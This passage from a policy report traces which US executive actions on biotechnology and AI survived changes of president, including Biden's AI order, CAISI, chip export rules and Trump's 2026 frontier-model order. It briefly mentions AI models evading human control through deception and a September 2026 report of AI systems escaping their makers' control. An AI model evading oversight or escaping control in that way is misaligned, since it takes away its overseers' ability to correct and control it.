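Critics point to the outbreaks that the government has faced without a working office, including measles at home and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These outbreaks are a reason to want such an office, but they do not show that 20 people in the White House would have stopped any of them. The stronger complaint is that no other White House unit had the job of coordinating the departments of health, agriculture and defence, which each handle part of an outbreak.

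Trump has used another section of the same 2022 law quite fully. It requires the science office to review its policies on risky biological research and restricts funding for such work in countries of concern. His order on pathogen experiments cites that section as its legal authority. He wanted the power it gave him but not the adviser provided by the other section, though the two have been equally binding since 2022.

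### Biden's order on the bioeconomy

"Bioeconomy" usually means the industries that use living organisms or their parts to make products such as medicines, fuels and materials. In 2020 the National Academies recommended a government-wide body, led by the White House, to protect and develop the bioeconomy. A task force convened by Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, made similar proposals in April 2022.

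Biden signed Executive Order 14081 on 12 September 2022. It set deadlines for reviews of research goals, biological data, manufacturing, training and regulation, and led to a National Bioeconomy Board in 2024. Trump rescinded it on 14 March 2025, in an order that also cancelled other Biden measures. The White House said Biden had used environmental policy as a cover for radical biotechnology projects.

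Trump's decision to rescind Biden's bioeconomy order probably had more to do with Biden and the order's climate aims than with biotechnology. Trump's first administration held a White House summit on the bioeconomy in 2019, and his 2025 order on pathogens listed global leadership in biotechnology among its aims. He could not rescind the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed five weeks before the bioeconomy order. The act calls for a national research initiative in engineering biology, though Congress has to fund the work every year.

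### The biotechnology commission's route through Congress

While Biden's agencies were working through their deadlines, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was preparing advice that did not depend on him. Congress had created the commission in the defence law of December 2021. Its chair is the Republican senator Todd Young, and its members include legislators from both parties, such as the Democratic representative Ro Khanna, and experts from outside Congress. Like the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, it includes legislators who can put their own recommendations into bills.

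The commission sent Congress proposals for the Pentagon in May 2024, before its final report, and several entered the defence law for fiscal 2025 that December (NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024)). Biden signed that law during the transition, leaving Trump's officials to carry it out.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published its final report in April 2025, less than a month after Trump cancelled Biden's order. The commission made 49 recommendations and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It recommended a national biotechnology coordination office in the White House, which would have restored part of what Trump had just removed, but by law and mainly to compete with China. Members of Congress introduced a bill to create the office soon afterwards, according to the Congressional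 Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*.

Trump signed the defence law for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. The table compares some of the commission's main proposals with that law's provisions.

| Commission's proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep government suppliers away from Chinese biotechnology companies that pose a security threat | Adopted through the BIOSECURE Act, which is part of the law |
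| Build American plants to make biological products that the Pentagon needs | Adopted, with competitive awards for US facilities |
| Give biotechnology clear leadership in government | Partly adopted: a management office in the Pentagon, but the White House office remained a separate bill |
| Spend at least $15 billion over five years | Not adopted; the Pentagon office must rely on existing research money |

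The BIOSECURE Act is the most far-reaching of these measures. It restricts federal agencies from contracting with "biotechnology companies of concern", and firms that deal with those companies can lose federal contracts and grants if they do not comply (Goodwin, *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions*, 2025). The act is weak evidence of the commission's influence, because legislators introduced the first version in January 2024, more than a year before the final report, and spent two years arguing over it.

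The commission seems to have had more influence on the rest of the package. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* describes a requirement for the Pentagon to write a full biotechnology strategy and support innovation across the armed services, and the commission had sent Congress detailed proposals on both subjects. The Pentagon's own research leaders may have wanted the same things, so the commission's main contribution could have been supplying ready-to-use text.

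The commission tracks what happens to its own recommendations, as Heritage and the Solarium Commission do. It reports that by 1 August 2026, 40 of the 49 recommendations had received some action in the House or Senate, and 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations "either in full or in part" had become law (NSCEB (2026)). It also counted nine recommendations in White House executive actions.

The 26 provisions represent at most 53% of the 49 recommendations, and the share enacted in full must be a good deal lower, because one recommendation can produce several provisions and a provision can carry out only a small part of a recommendation. The total may also include the measures of December 2024, which came before the report. The count of 40 recommendations with "legislative action" is an even looser measure, because most bills that a committee considers never become law.

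The number of provisions in law was also 26 on 1 June (NSCEB (2026)). Over the next two months, Congress acted on four more recommendations but enacted no new provisions. The commission's recommendations become law mainly through the annual defence bill, and the bill for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026.

Of the provisions already in law, only those Trump inherited from Biden in January 2025 have faced a new president from the other party. The provisions do not seem to divide the parties much, since both want to compete with China in biotechnology. A lack of money is more likely to weaken them, because a future Pentagon could keep the management office open but give it almost no funding.

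## Which parts of the AI executive orders survived a change of president?

Federal AI policy has passed to a president of the other party three times since 2016, which hasn't yet happened to most of the biotechnology commission's recommendations. Much of the AI policy rested on executive orders, which are easy to revoke. Quite a lot of it survived anyway, often because the new president signed a replacement that kept most of the content. Duties on private companies have been the least likely to survive.

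### Obama's reports, 2016–17

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with 23 recommendations, and a plan that set seven priorities for federal AI research. Officials had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. A third report, on automation and jobs, came out in December, a month before Donald Trump's inauguration.

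None of these documents were binding, so Trump had nothing to revoke. His Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said in March 2017 that he was not worried about AI replacing workers, which he said was 50 to 100 years away. The White House science office, which had produced the main report, had no confirmed director for nearly two years. The jobs report had very little effect on the new administration. Its proposals included stronger unemployment insurance and a higher minimum wage, which most Republicans had opposed long before anyone linked them to AI.

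Much more of the research plan survived. Trump's officials updated it in June 2019, keeping all seven priorities and adding an eighth, partnerships with industry. Joe Biden's officials kept those eight in 2023 and added international cooperation. The plan covered subjects such as AI safety, shared datasets and technical standards, on which the funding agencies already had programmes, and it cost no company anything. The same career officials could keep using it under any president.

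### Why Biden kept Trump's AI orders

Trump signed two AI orders in his first term. Executive order 13859, in February 2019, directed agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, share data and computing power with researchers, and train more specialists. It also led to a memorandum on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election. Executive order 13960, signed on 3 December 2020, listed principles for trustworthy use of AI within the government and required most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they used.

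New presidents often move early against late-term actions like the second order. On his first day, Biden revoked several of Trump's orders on federal regulation, but he left both AI orders in force. Presidents rarely explain why they leave an order alone, so his reasons must be inferred. Neither order put duties on companies or dealt with an issue the parties had fought an election over. The inventories also suited Democrats who wanted to know how agencies were using AI on the public.

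Biden would also have gained little by revoking the orders, because Congress had already written much of the same policy into law. The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed on 27 December 2020 as part of a spending package, required OMB to tell agencies how to use AI and manage its risks. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence law that Congress passed over Trump's veto.

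The National AI Initiative Act went further than Trump's orders in several ways:

- It created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and a committee of outside advisers.
- It told the standards agency NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks.
- It set up a task force to plan a shared computing resource for researchers.
- It authorised more than $6 billion over five years, though Congress still had to provide the money each year.

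Trump's staff opened the new White House office on 12 January 2021, eight days before his term ended. Its first director, Lynne Parker, stayed on under Biden until 2022 and returned to the science office under Trump in 2025, where she helped run the consultation on the AI Action Plan. Her career supports the view that people carry policy from one administration to the next, although she also had a statute to work with. That statute was still in the US Code in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the law.

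Congress also made the inventories a legal requirement in December 2022, through the Advancing American AI Act. Trump had first required them after losing the 2020 election, and the requirement has survived Biden's term and Trump's return to office.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered safety, competition, workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements in it. The most contested applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model". The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such a risk were making it much easier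 for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

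Companies above the threshold had to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ calculations in about 12 days.

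Most of the other requirements gave agencies a task and a deadline. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity, and the Defense Department had 120 days to commission a National Academies study of AI and biological risks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write safety guidelines for companies that run critical infrastructure, and officials then had another 240 days to take steps towards making suitable parts compulsory. The department published its guidelines in late April 2024, which put the second deadline in late December, during the transition to Trump. Biden left office without making the guidelines compulsory.

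### The revocation

Trump revoked executive order 14110 a few hours after his inauguration on 20 January 2025. It was the 59th of 78 items in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The general reasons given at the top were about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

Trump gave reasons specific to AI on 23 January, when he signed executive order 14179. In it, he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In an accompanying fact sheet, the administration objected to burdensome requirements on companies. That objection applies best to the reporting duty, since most of Biden's order gave instructions to agencies, not companies. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, which probably explains why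 Trump repealed Biden's order before any review of its parts.

Revoking Biden's AI order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, so Trump's order 14179 began a review of those actions. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on government AI "as necessary". Officials therefore decided on each piece of Biden's policy separately, and its legal basis affected how much choice they had.

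| Piece | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | No federal duty; developers share information voluntarily |
| Inventories of government AI | Order 13960, then a 2022 statute | Still required every year |
| Risk rules for government AI | AI in Government Act of 2020, carried out through OMB memoranda | Kept in a revised form |
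| Chief AI officers | Order 14110 and an OMB memorandum | Still required, under a new memorandum |
| Research computing pilot | Planned under the National AI Initiative Act; started by order 14110 | Still a pilot |
| AI Safety Institute | A Commerce Department decision, without a statute of its own | Renamed twice; short of money and leadership |

### Reports from developers

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Critics, many of them Republicans, thought this stretched a law meant for emergencies. The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a rule in September requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office, so the duty ended with the order.

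No federal measure has restored it. The order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 does not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

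Biden's computing threshold has lasted longer than the duty attached to it. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Other regulators might have chosen this convenient number anyway, but California's definition closely follows the wording of Biden's order. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws could still put the California law at risk.

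Biden had also built on one of Trump's ideas. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order called for the companies to also report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed both requirements in January 2024 but did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

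Revoking Biden's order removed the reports on AI training that he had added, but left in place Trump's own instruction to write the customer rule. Both drew their legal authority from a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect. Officials could therefore still write the customer rule, or even restore the reports, without asking Congress.

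### The memoranda and the chief AI officers

Under Biden's order, OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 that autumn, on how they buy it. Trump's OMB replaced both memoranda with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025, ten days after its deadline.

Despite his part in Project 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, kept much of Biden's structure in the memorandum on AI use. One reason is that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum", according to a footnote in Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB could therefore rewrite Biden's guidance but not cancel it without issuing a replacement. Biden's OMB had issued that guidance, M-24-10, about two and a half years after the act's 270-day deadline.

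| Subject | Biden's memoranda, 2024 | Trump's memoranda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | Separate categories for uses that affect rights and safety | One "high-impact" category |
| Deadline for safeguards on those uses | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Uses presumed sensitive | Included election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent | Those two dropped |
| Exemptions from safeguards | Allowed | Allowed, with a public summary of each |
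| Suppliers' use of government data | No equivalent ban | No training of commercial models on non-public data without the agency's consent |
| Choice of supplier | Competition encouraged | Competition encouraged, with a preference for American AI |

Agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and stop using it if they cannot meet the requirements. The separate Biden-era duty to look for and reduce unfair differences between groups is gone, though the impact assessment must cover effects on civil rights and describe any data on legally protected groups. As under Biden, OMB lists uses that it presumes to be sensitive but lets each agency make the final decision, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

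The White House presented the change as a break with the past, and its *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2025) promised a "forward-leaning" approach in place of a "risk-averse" one. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compared the memos with Biden's versions and found the similarities more striking than the differences. The text of the memos better supports Brookings' view. But Brookings was writing a month after they were published, too early to know how strictly agencies would apply the safeguards, and a longer deadline and a more enthusiastic tone may have encouraged some agencies to treat them lightly.

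The chief AI officer posts survived the change of president, although no statute required them. Biden's order and M-24-10 created the posts, and at least 57 agencies had filled them by July 2024. Trump's memo M-25-21 required every agency to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer within 60 days. It cited as authority order 14179 and Trump's earlier order 13960, which in 2020 had required agencies to name an official responsible for AI. Biden had raised that official's rank and widened the job, so Trump's staff could keep the post as a continuation of their earlier policy.

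The Trump administration kept the post of chief AI officer in federal agencies but changed its purpose. The White House now describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", whereas Biden's memorandum gave them more responsibility for managing risk. They still track high-impact uses of AI and approve exemptions, so the person who promotes AI in an agency also decides when its safeguards can be waived.

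The officers' posts are less secure than the inventories. A future budget director could abolish the posts in a new memorandum, and the council the officers sit on will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. Agencies' plans for complying with the guidance are more secure, because the 2020 act requires a new plan every two years until 2036.

### A shared computer for researchers

The idea of a national computing resource for AI researchers came largely from universities, which could not afford the machines companies used. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University called for a "national research cloud" in the spring of 2020. The National Security Commission on AI, an independent body Congress created in 2018, also supported the idea. Congress then provided for a planning task force in the National AI Initiative Act. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending about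 $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource.

Biden could not provide that money by executive order. He told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot within 90 days, and it opened in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, many of them companies that contributed computing time or software. The foundation's ordinary powers already allowed it to support researchers, so the pilot continued after Trump revoked order 14110, and his AI Action Plan endorsed it.

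This is one of the clearer cases of outside advice that lasted, though on a much smaller scale than the advisers wanted. In 2023 and again in 2025, legislators introduced a bill to make the resource permanent. Without such a law, the programme depends on the foundation's yearly budget and company donations. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft gain future customers from the arrangement, which may help explain why it has had few opponents.

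### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after order 14110. The institute was part of NIST and took on much of the work that the order gave NIST, such as guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. But neither the order nor Congress created the institute by name. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting duty that Trump later cancelled.

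In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. Congress did not, so the new administration could have closed it without a vote. Its director left in February 2025, and the department said nothing definite about the institute's future for several months.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had co-chaired Trump's transition, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported his complaint that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The work changed less than his remarks suggest. CAISI would stay in NIST and be industry's main contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025), and it would still write guidance and evaluate systems, according to Nextgov's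 *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI. Cyberattacks and weapons were also the first two dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model. Lutnick's examples left out the third, a model that evades human control. That omission looked riskier by September 2026, when reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control led Trump to ask companies to police themselves.

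The centre has had a difficult second year under Trump. In April 2026 the department hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking about this in August. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some critics fear its informal reporting line to the White House will let officials soften its findings. Others think being closer to Trump could bring it more money.

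CAISI counts as a lasting institution if the test is whether officials still evaluate AI models for the government. The quality of their work is harder to judge because the results are no longer public. A statute would not have guaranteed a good director, as the National Cyber Director's office shows, but Congress could have required the centre to publish its evaluations.

The center's name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term.

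The change has had little legal effect so far. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that existing definitions stay as they are for now. Biden's order 14110 and Trump's order 14179 both took their definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act, which a president cannot amend alone.

### Federal land for data centres

The idea behind Biden's order on data centres outlasted both his presidency and the order. By 2024 AI companies were struggling to find sites with enough electricity, and building permits could take years. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia discussed the problem with White House officials that September. In November OpenAI published a plan for "AI economic zones", where state and federal governments would speed up permits in return for public benefits such as computing time for universities.

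The federal leases only loosely resemble OpenAI's zones. They are closer to what the Energy Department had been doing since 2023, when it began offering surplus land around its old nuclear weapons sites to companies that wanted to build clean power plants. The industry probably persuaded the White House that the problem was urgent, but officials already had a method they could adapt.

Biden signed executive order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites for very large AI data centres, and set a timetable that fell almost entirely in Trump's term. Trump did not include it among the orders he revoked on 20 January. The next day he told reporters that he would like to see federal land opened up for data centres.

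When Trump's Energy Department listed its 16 possible sites in April 2025, it kept the target in Biden's order of starting operations by the end of 2027. On 23 July Trump signed executive order 14318, one of the three AI orders described in HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. Order 14318 revoked Biden's order but still offered federal land.

| Subject | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
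|---|---|---|
| Land | Leases on Defense and Energy department sites | Sites from the Interior, Energy and Defense departments |
| Electricity | Developers to match their use with new clean power | Support for gas, coal, nuclear and other constant sources |
| Workers | High labour standards | No such condition |
| Timetable | Construction to start by January 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 | No overall timetable |
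| Main help for builders | Leases and coordinated permits | Faster environmental reviews and possible financial support |

Trump's officials removed the conditions that came from Biden's climate and labour policies and kept the part that companies wanted. The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department chose four of the sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Both administrations have therefore adopted the recommendation, but no data centre had been completed as a result by August 2026. Large construction projects take years, and the next president will probably decide the terms for any sites that are still empty in 2029.

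### The chip rule that did not survive

The Biden administration announced the Commerce Department's "Framework for AI Diffusion" the day before it signed the data-centre order. The framework sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, countries such as China and Russia remained largely shut out, and roughly 120 others, including India, Poland and Israel, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed AI models, again using the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

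Supporters of the rule wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic broadly backed it and suggested changes. Nvidia attacked it as a threat to American leadership, and governments in the middle group resented their treatment. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

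Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

Agency rules are usually slow to reverse, but export controls are mostly exempt from the requirement to consult the public first. That exemption let Biden's officials issue a complicated rule in their last week and Trump's officials drop it just as quickly. Companies also had four months before they had to comply, which gave opponents time to lobby before anyone had built a business around the new limits.

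Both policies were late-term actions on AI infrastructure, and Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress when he considered them. The main difference was whom they burdened. The land policy offered companies something they had asked for, and Trump could remove the conditions they disliked. The chip rule was meant to limit exports, so little would remain without those limits. Older restrictions on chip exports to China continued under Trump, and his Action Plan proposed new checks on where chips end up, but his administration preferred to negotiate with individual governments.

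### How fully did agencies carry out the orders?

An order can remain in force without agencies carrying it out. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined the requirements in Trump's first AI orders, 13859 and 13960, and in the AI in Government Act. They could verify from public sources that the government had carried out fewer than 40% of them. Under order 13859, OMB had asked agencies for plans describing their powers to regulate AI, but 88% of the agencies they examined had not published one. About half or more had not published an inventory of their AI.

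Some of those agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the study probably understates their progress. It covers the last two years of Trump's first term and the first two of Biden's, and it reflects poorly on both presidents. Biden kept the orders, but that did not make agencies follow them. The Stanford researchers blamed a lack of leadership, staff and money, much as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had when it explained the slow progress on Obama's cybersecurity review.

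The AI inventories that began under Trump's order improved slowly. In December 2023, three years after he signed it, GAO reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had supplied complete information. OMB had still not issued the guidance that Congress required in 2020.

Biden's 2023 order had a much better early record. GAO checked 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that officials had fully carried out all of them. In October 2024, the White House said that agencies had completed on time every action due in the order's first year. That claim deserves some caution because officials were assessing their own work a week before an election, but it is consistent with GAO's independent check. The order had short deadlines, named officials and close attention from senior White House staff, which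 the earlier orders had mostly lacked.

Finishing tasks on time did little to protect them. Agencies could meet many of the requirements by publishing a report or holding a meeting, which left the next administration nothing it had to continue. The steps that would have bound companies took longer, so the developer reporting rule was still a draft when Trump's officials took over.

Order 14179 set deadlines for only two tasks, the Action Plan and the revised memoranda, and officials completed both no more than ten days late. The order set no final deadline for its largest task, the review of everything done under Biden's order. It also did not require officials to publish what they had reviewed, so outsiders have to check one policy at a time to find out what survived.

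## Do transitions matter more than crises in the middle of a term?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and about 16 months later he signed an AI order of his own that gave agencies some similar tasks. There had been no presidential election in between, but in April 2026 Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos Preview model widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If a shock like that can change federal policy in the middle of a term, advocates may be paying too much attention to the weeks around an inauguration.

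John Kingdon thought a focusing event could open a policy window just as a new president could. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such events in *After Disaster* (1997), comparing how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters usually drew attention, but they led to more lasting changes where specialists had already organised around a set of proposals. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers had proposals ready for reducing future damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly debated relief payments.

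Prepared advice helps in both crises and transitions, which makes their effects hard to separate. The most useful cases for comparing them are those where similar advice reached the same president before and after a crisis.

### A homeland security agency, before and after September 11

The Pentagon set up the US Commission on National Security/21st Century in 1998 to review the country's defences for the new century. Most people call it the Hart-Rudman commission after its chairs, former senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican. In 1999 it warned that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers, in attacks by hostile groups or states.

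The commission published its final report on 31 January 2001, eleven days after George W. Bush's inauguration. It recommended a National Homeland Security Agency built around FEMA, the federal disaster agency, that would also absorb the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. The proposal had bipartisan support and a detailed design, so it should have done well if a transition were all it needed.

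The proposal made little progress. Representative Mac Thornberry, a Republican, introduced a bill based on it in March, which had not reached a vote by September. In May Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to oversee a separate review of how the government would cope with an attack using weapons of mass destruction.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush created a White House office for homeland security by executive order but resisted a full department for months. Senator Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, introduced a bill in October that drew on the commission's work. As late as March 2002, Bush's spokesman was arguing that a new cabinet post would not solve the problem. Bush changed his mind in June and signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security that November. The department took in 22 organisations, including all four that the commission had named.

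The September 11 attacks probably explain the size of the Department of Homeland Security better than they explain the existence of some kind of homeland security agency. The president and the basic proposal were the same before and after the attacks, so the crisis is the obvious explanation for the change. But the attacks came less than eight months after the Hart-Rudman report, and new agencies often take longer than that to create. The homeland security law came about 22 months after the report. Congress took about as long to create CISA after a CSIS panel proposed a cybersecurity agency in January 2017, without any attack comparable to September 11. CISA was a much easier project, though, since Congress only had to reorganise part of one department.

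### Biden's first cybersecurity order

Biden's executive order 14028 is a less useful test because a crisis and a transition overlapped. In December 2020, weeks before his inauguration, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. The hackers had breached at least nine federal agencies. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in its email servers, and on 7 May criminals forced Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, to shut down.

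Biden signed the order on 12 May, giving agencies 180 days to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. The order also directed NIST to write security guidance for software suppliers and created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, much as another federal board investigates plane crashes. The pipeline attack can explain little of the order, because Anne Neuberger, Biden's cybersecurity adviser, had said in February that officials were already preparing an executive action. SolarWinds explains the rules on suppliers much better.

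Trump signed his first major cybersecurity order in 2017, 111 days after his inauguration, and Biden signed his 112 days after taking office. Russian hackers' theft of Democratic Party emails had kept cybersecurity in the news before Trump's order, but federal agencies had not just suffered a breach on the scale of SolarWinds. The timing of Biden's order may therefore have depended more on the calendar than on the crisis. The crisis seems to have had more effect on what Biden demanded, since Trump's order relied heavily on reports and assessments.

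Some of the stronger measures did not last. Trump's officials dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. The White House later dropped the government-wide requirement for security statements from software suppliers.

### Mythos and the order Trump set aside

The AI case has fewer such complications. Trump had been in office for more than a year when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and he had returned promising to remove restrictions on AI.

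Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of the programme, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government was already influencing who could use a private company's model, although it had no published procedure for doing so.

Five days later, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that they build on agreements the centre made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under Biden, and later renegotiated to suit Trump's priorities. Deals with three large companies often take more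 than a few weeks, so CAISI may well have started negotiating before Mythos appeared.

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order. Officials reportedly considered making government reviews of new models mandatory, then dropped the idea (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). By late May, the draft ruled out compulsory licensing and asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models.

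On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon, but the ceremony never took place. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributed this to a few last-minute calls. David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser, reportedly phoned Trump in the hours before the planned signing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reported that Sacks feared the voluntary reviews might become mandatory, even though the draft forbade licensing. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China.

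The dispute over the order divided Trump's own supporters. The former White House strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had sent him a letter urging him to sign it and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's political movement favoured regulating AI.

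Trump signed executive order 14409 in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio (2026) observed in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The order cut the maximum period for government access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

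Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won "the battle of delaying the executive order" but lost the war. Cooksey's reading seems closer to the text, which kept the provisions Sacks feared could become mandatory. But a two-thirds cut in the review period, won mostly by telephone in under two weeks, is more than most people who write agenda memos achieve.

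### What the June order does

The order gives agencies nine tasks, five of them due within 30 days and three within 60. Most are about defending computer systems. CISA must issue directives to protect civilian agencies and help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

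The section on advanced models has been more controversial. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), then lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does, though several news reports described it as 30 days before public release. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

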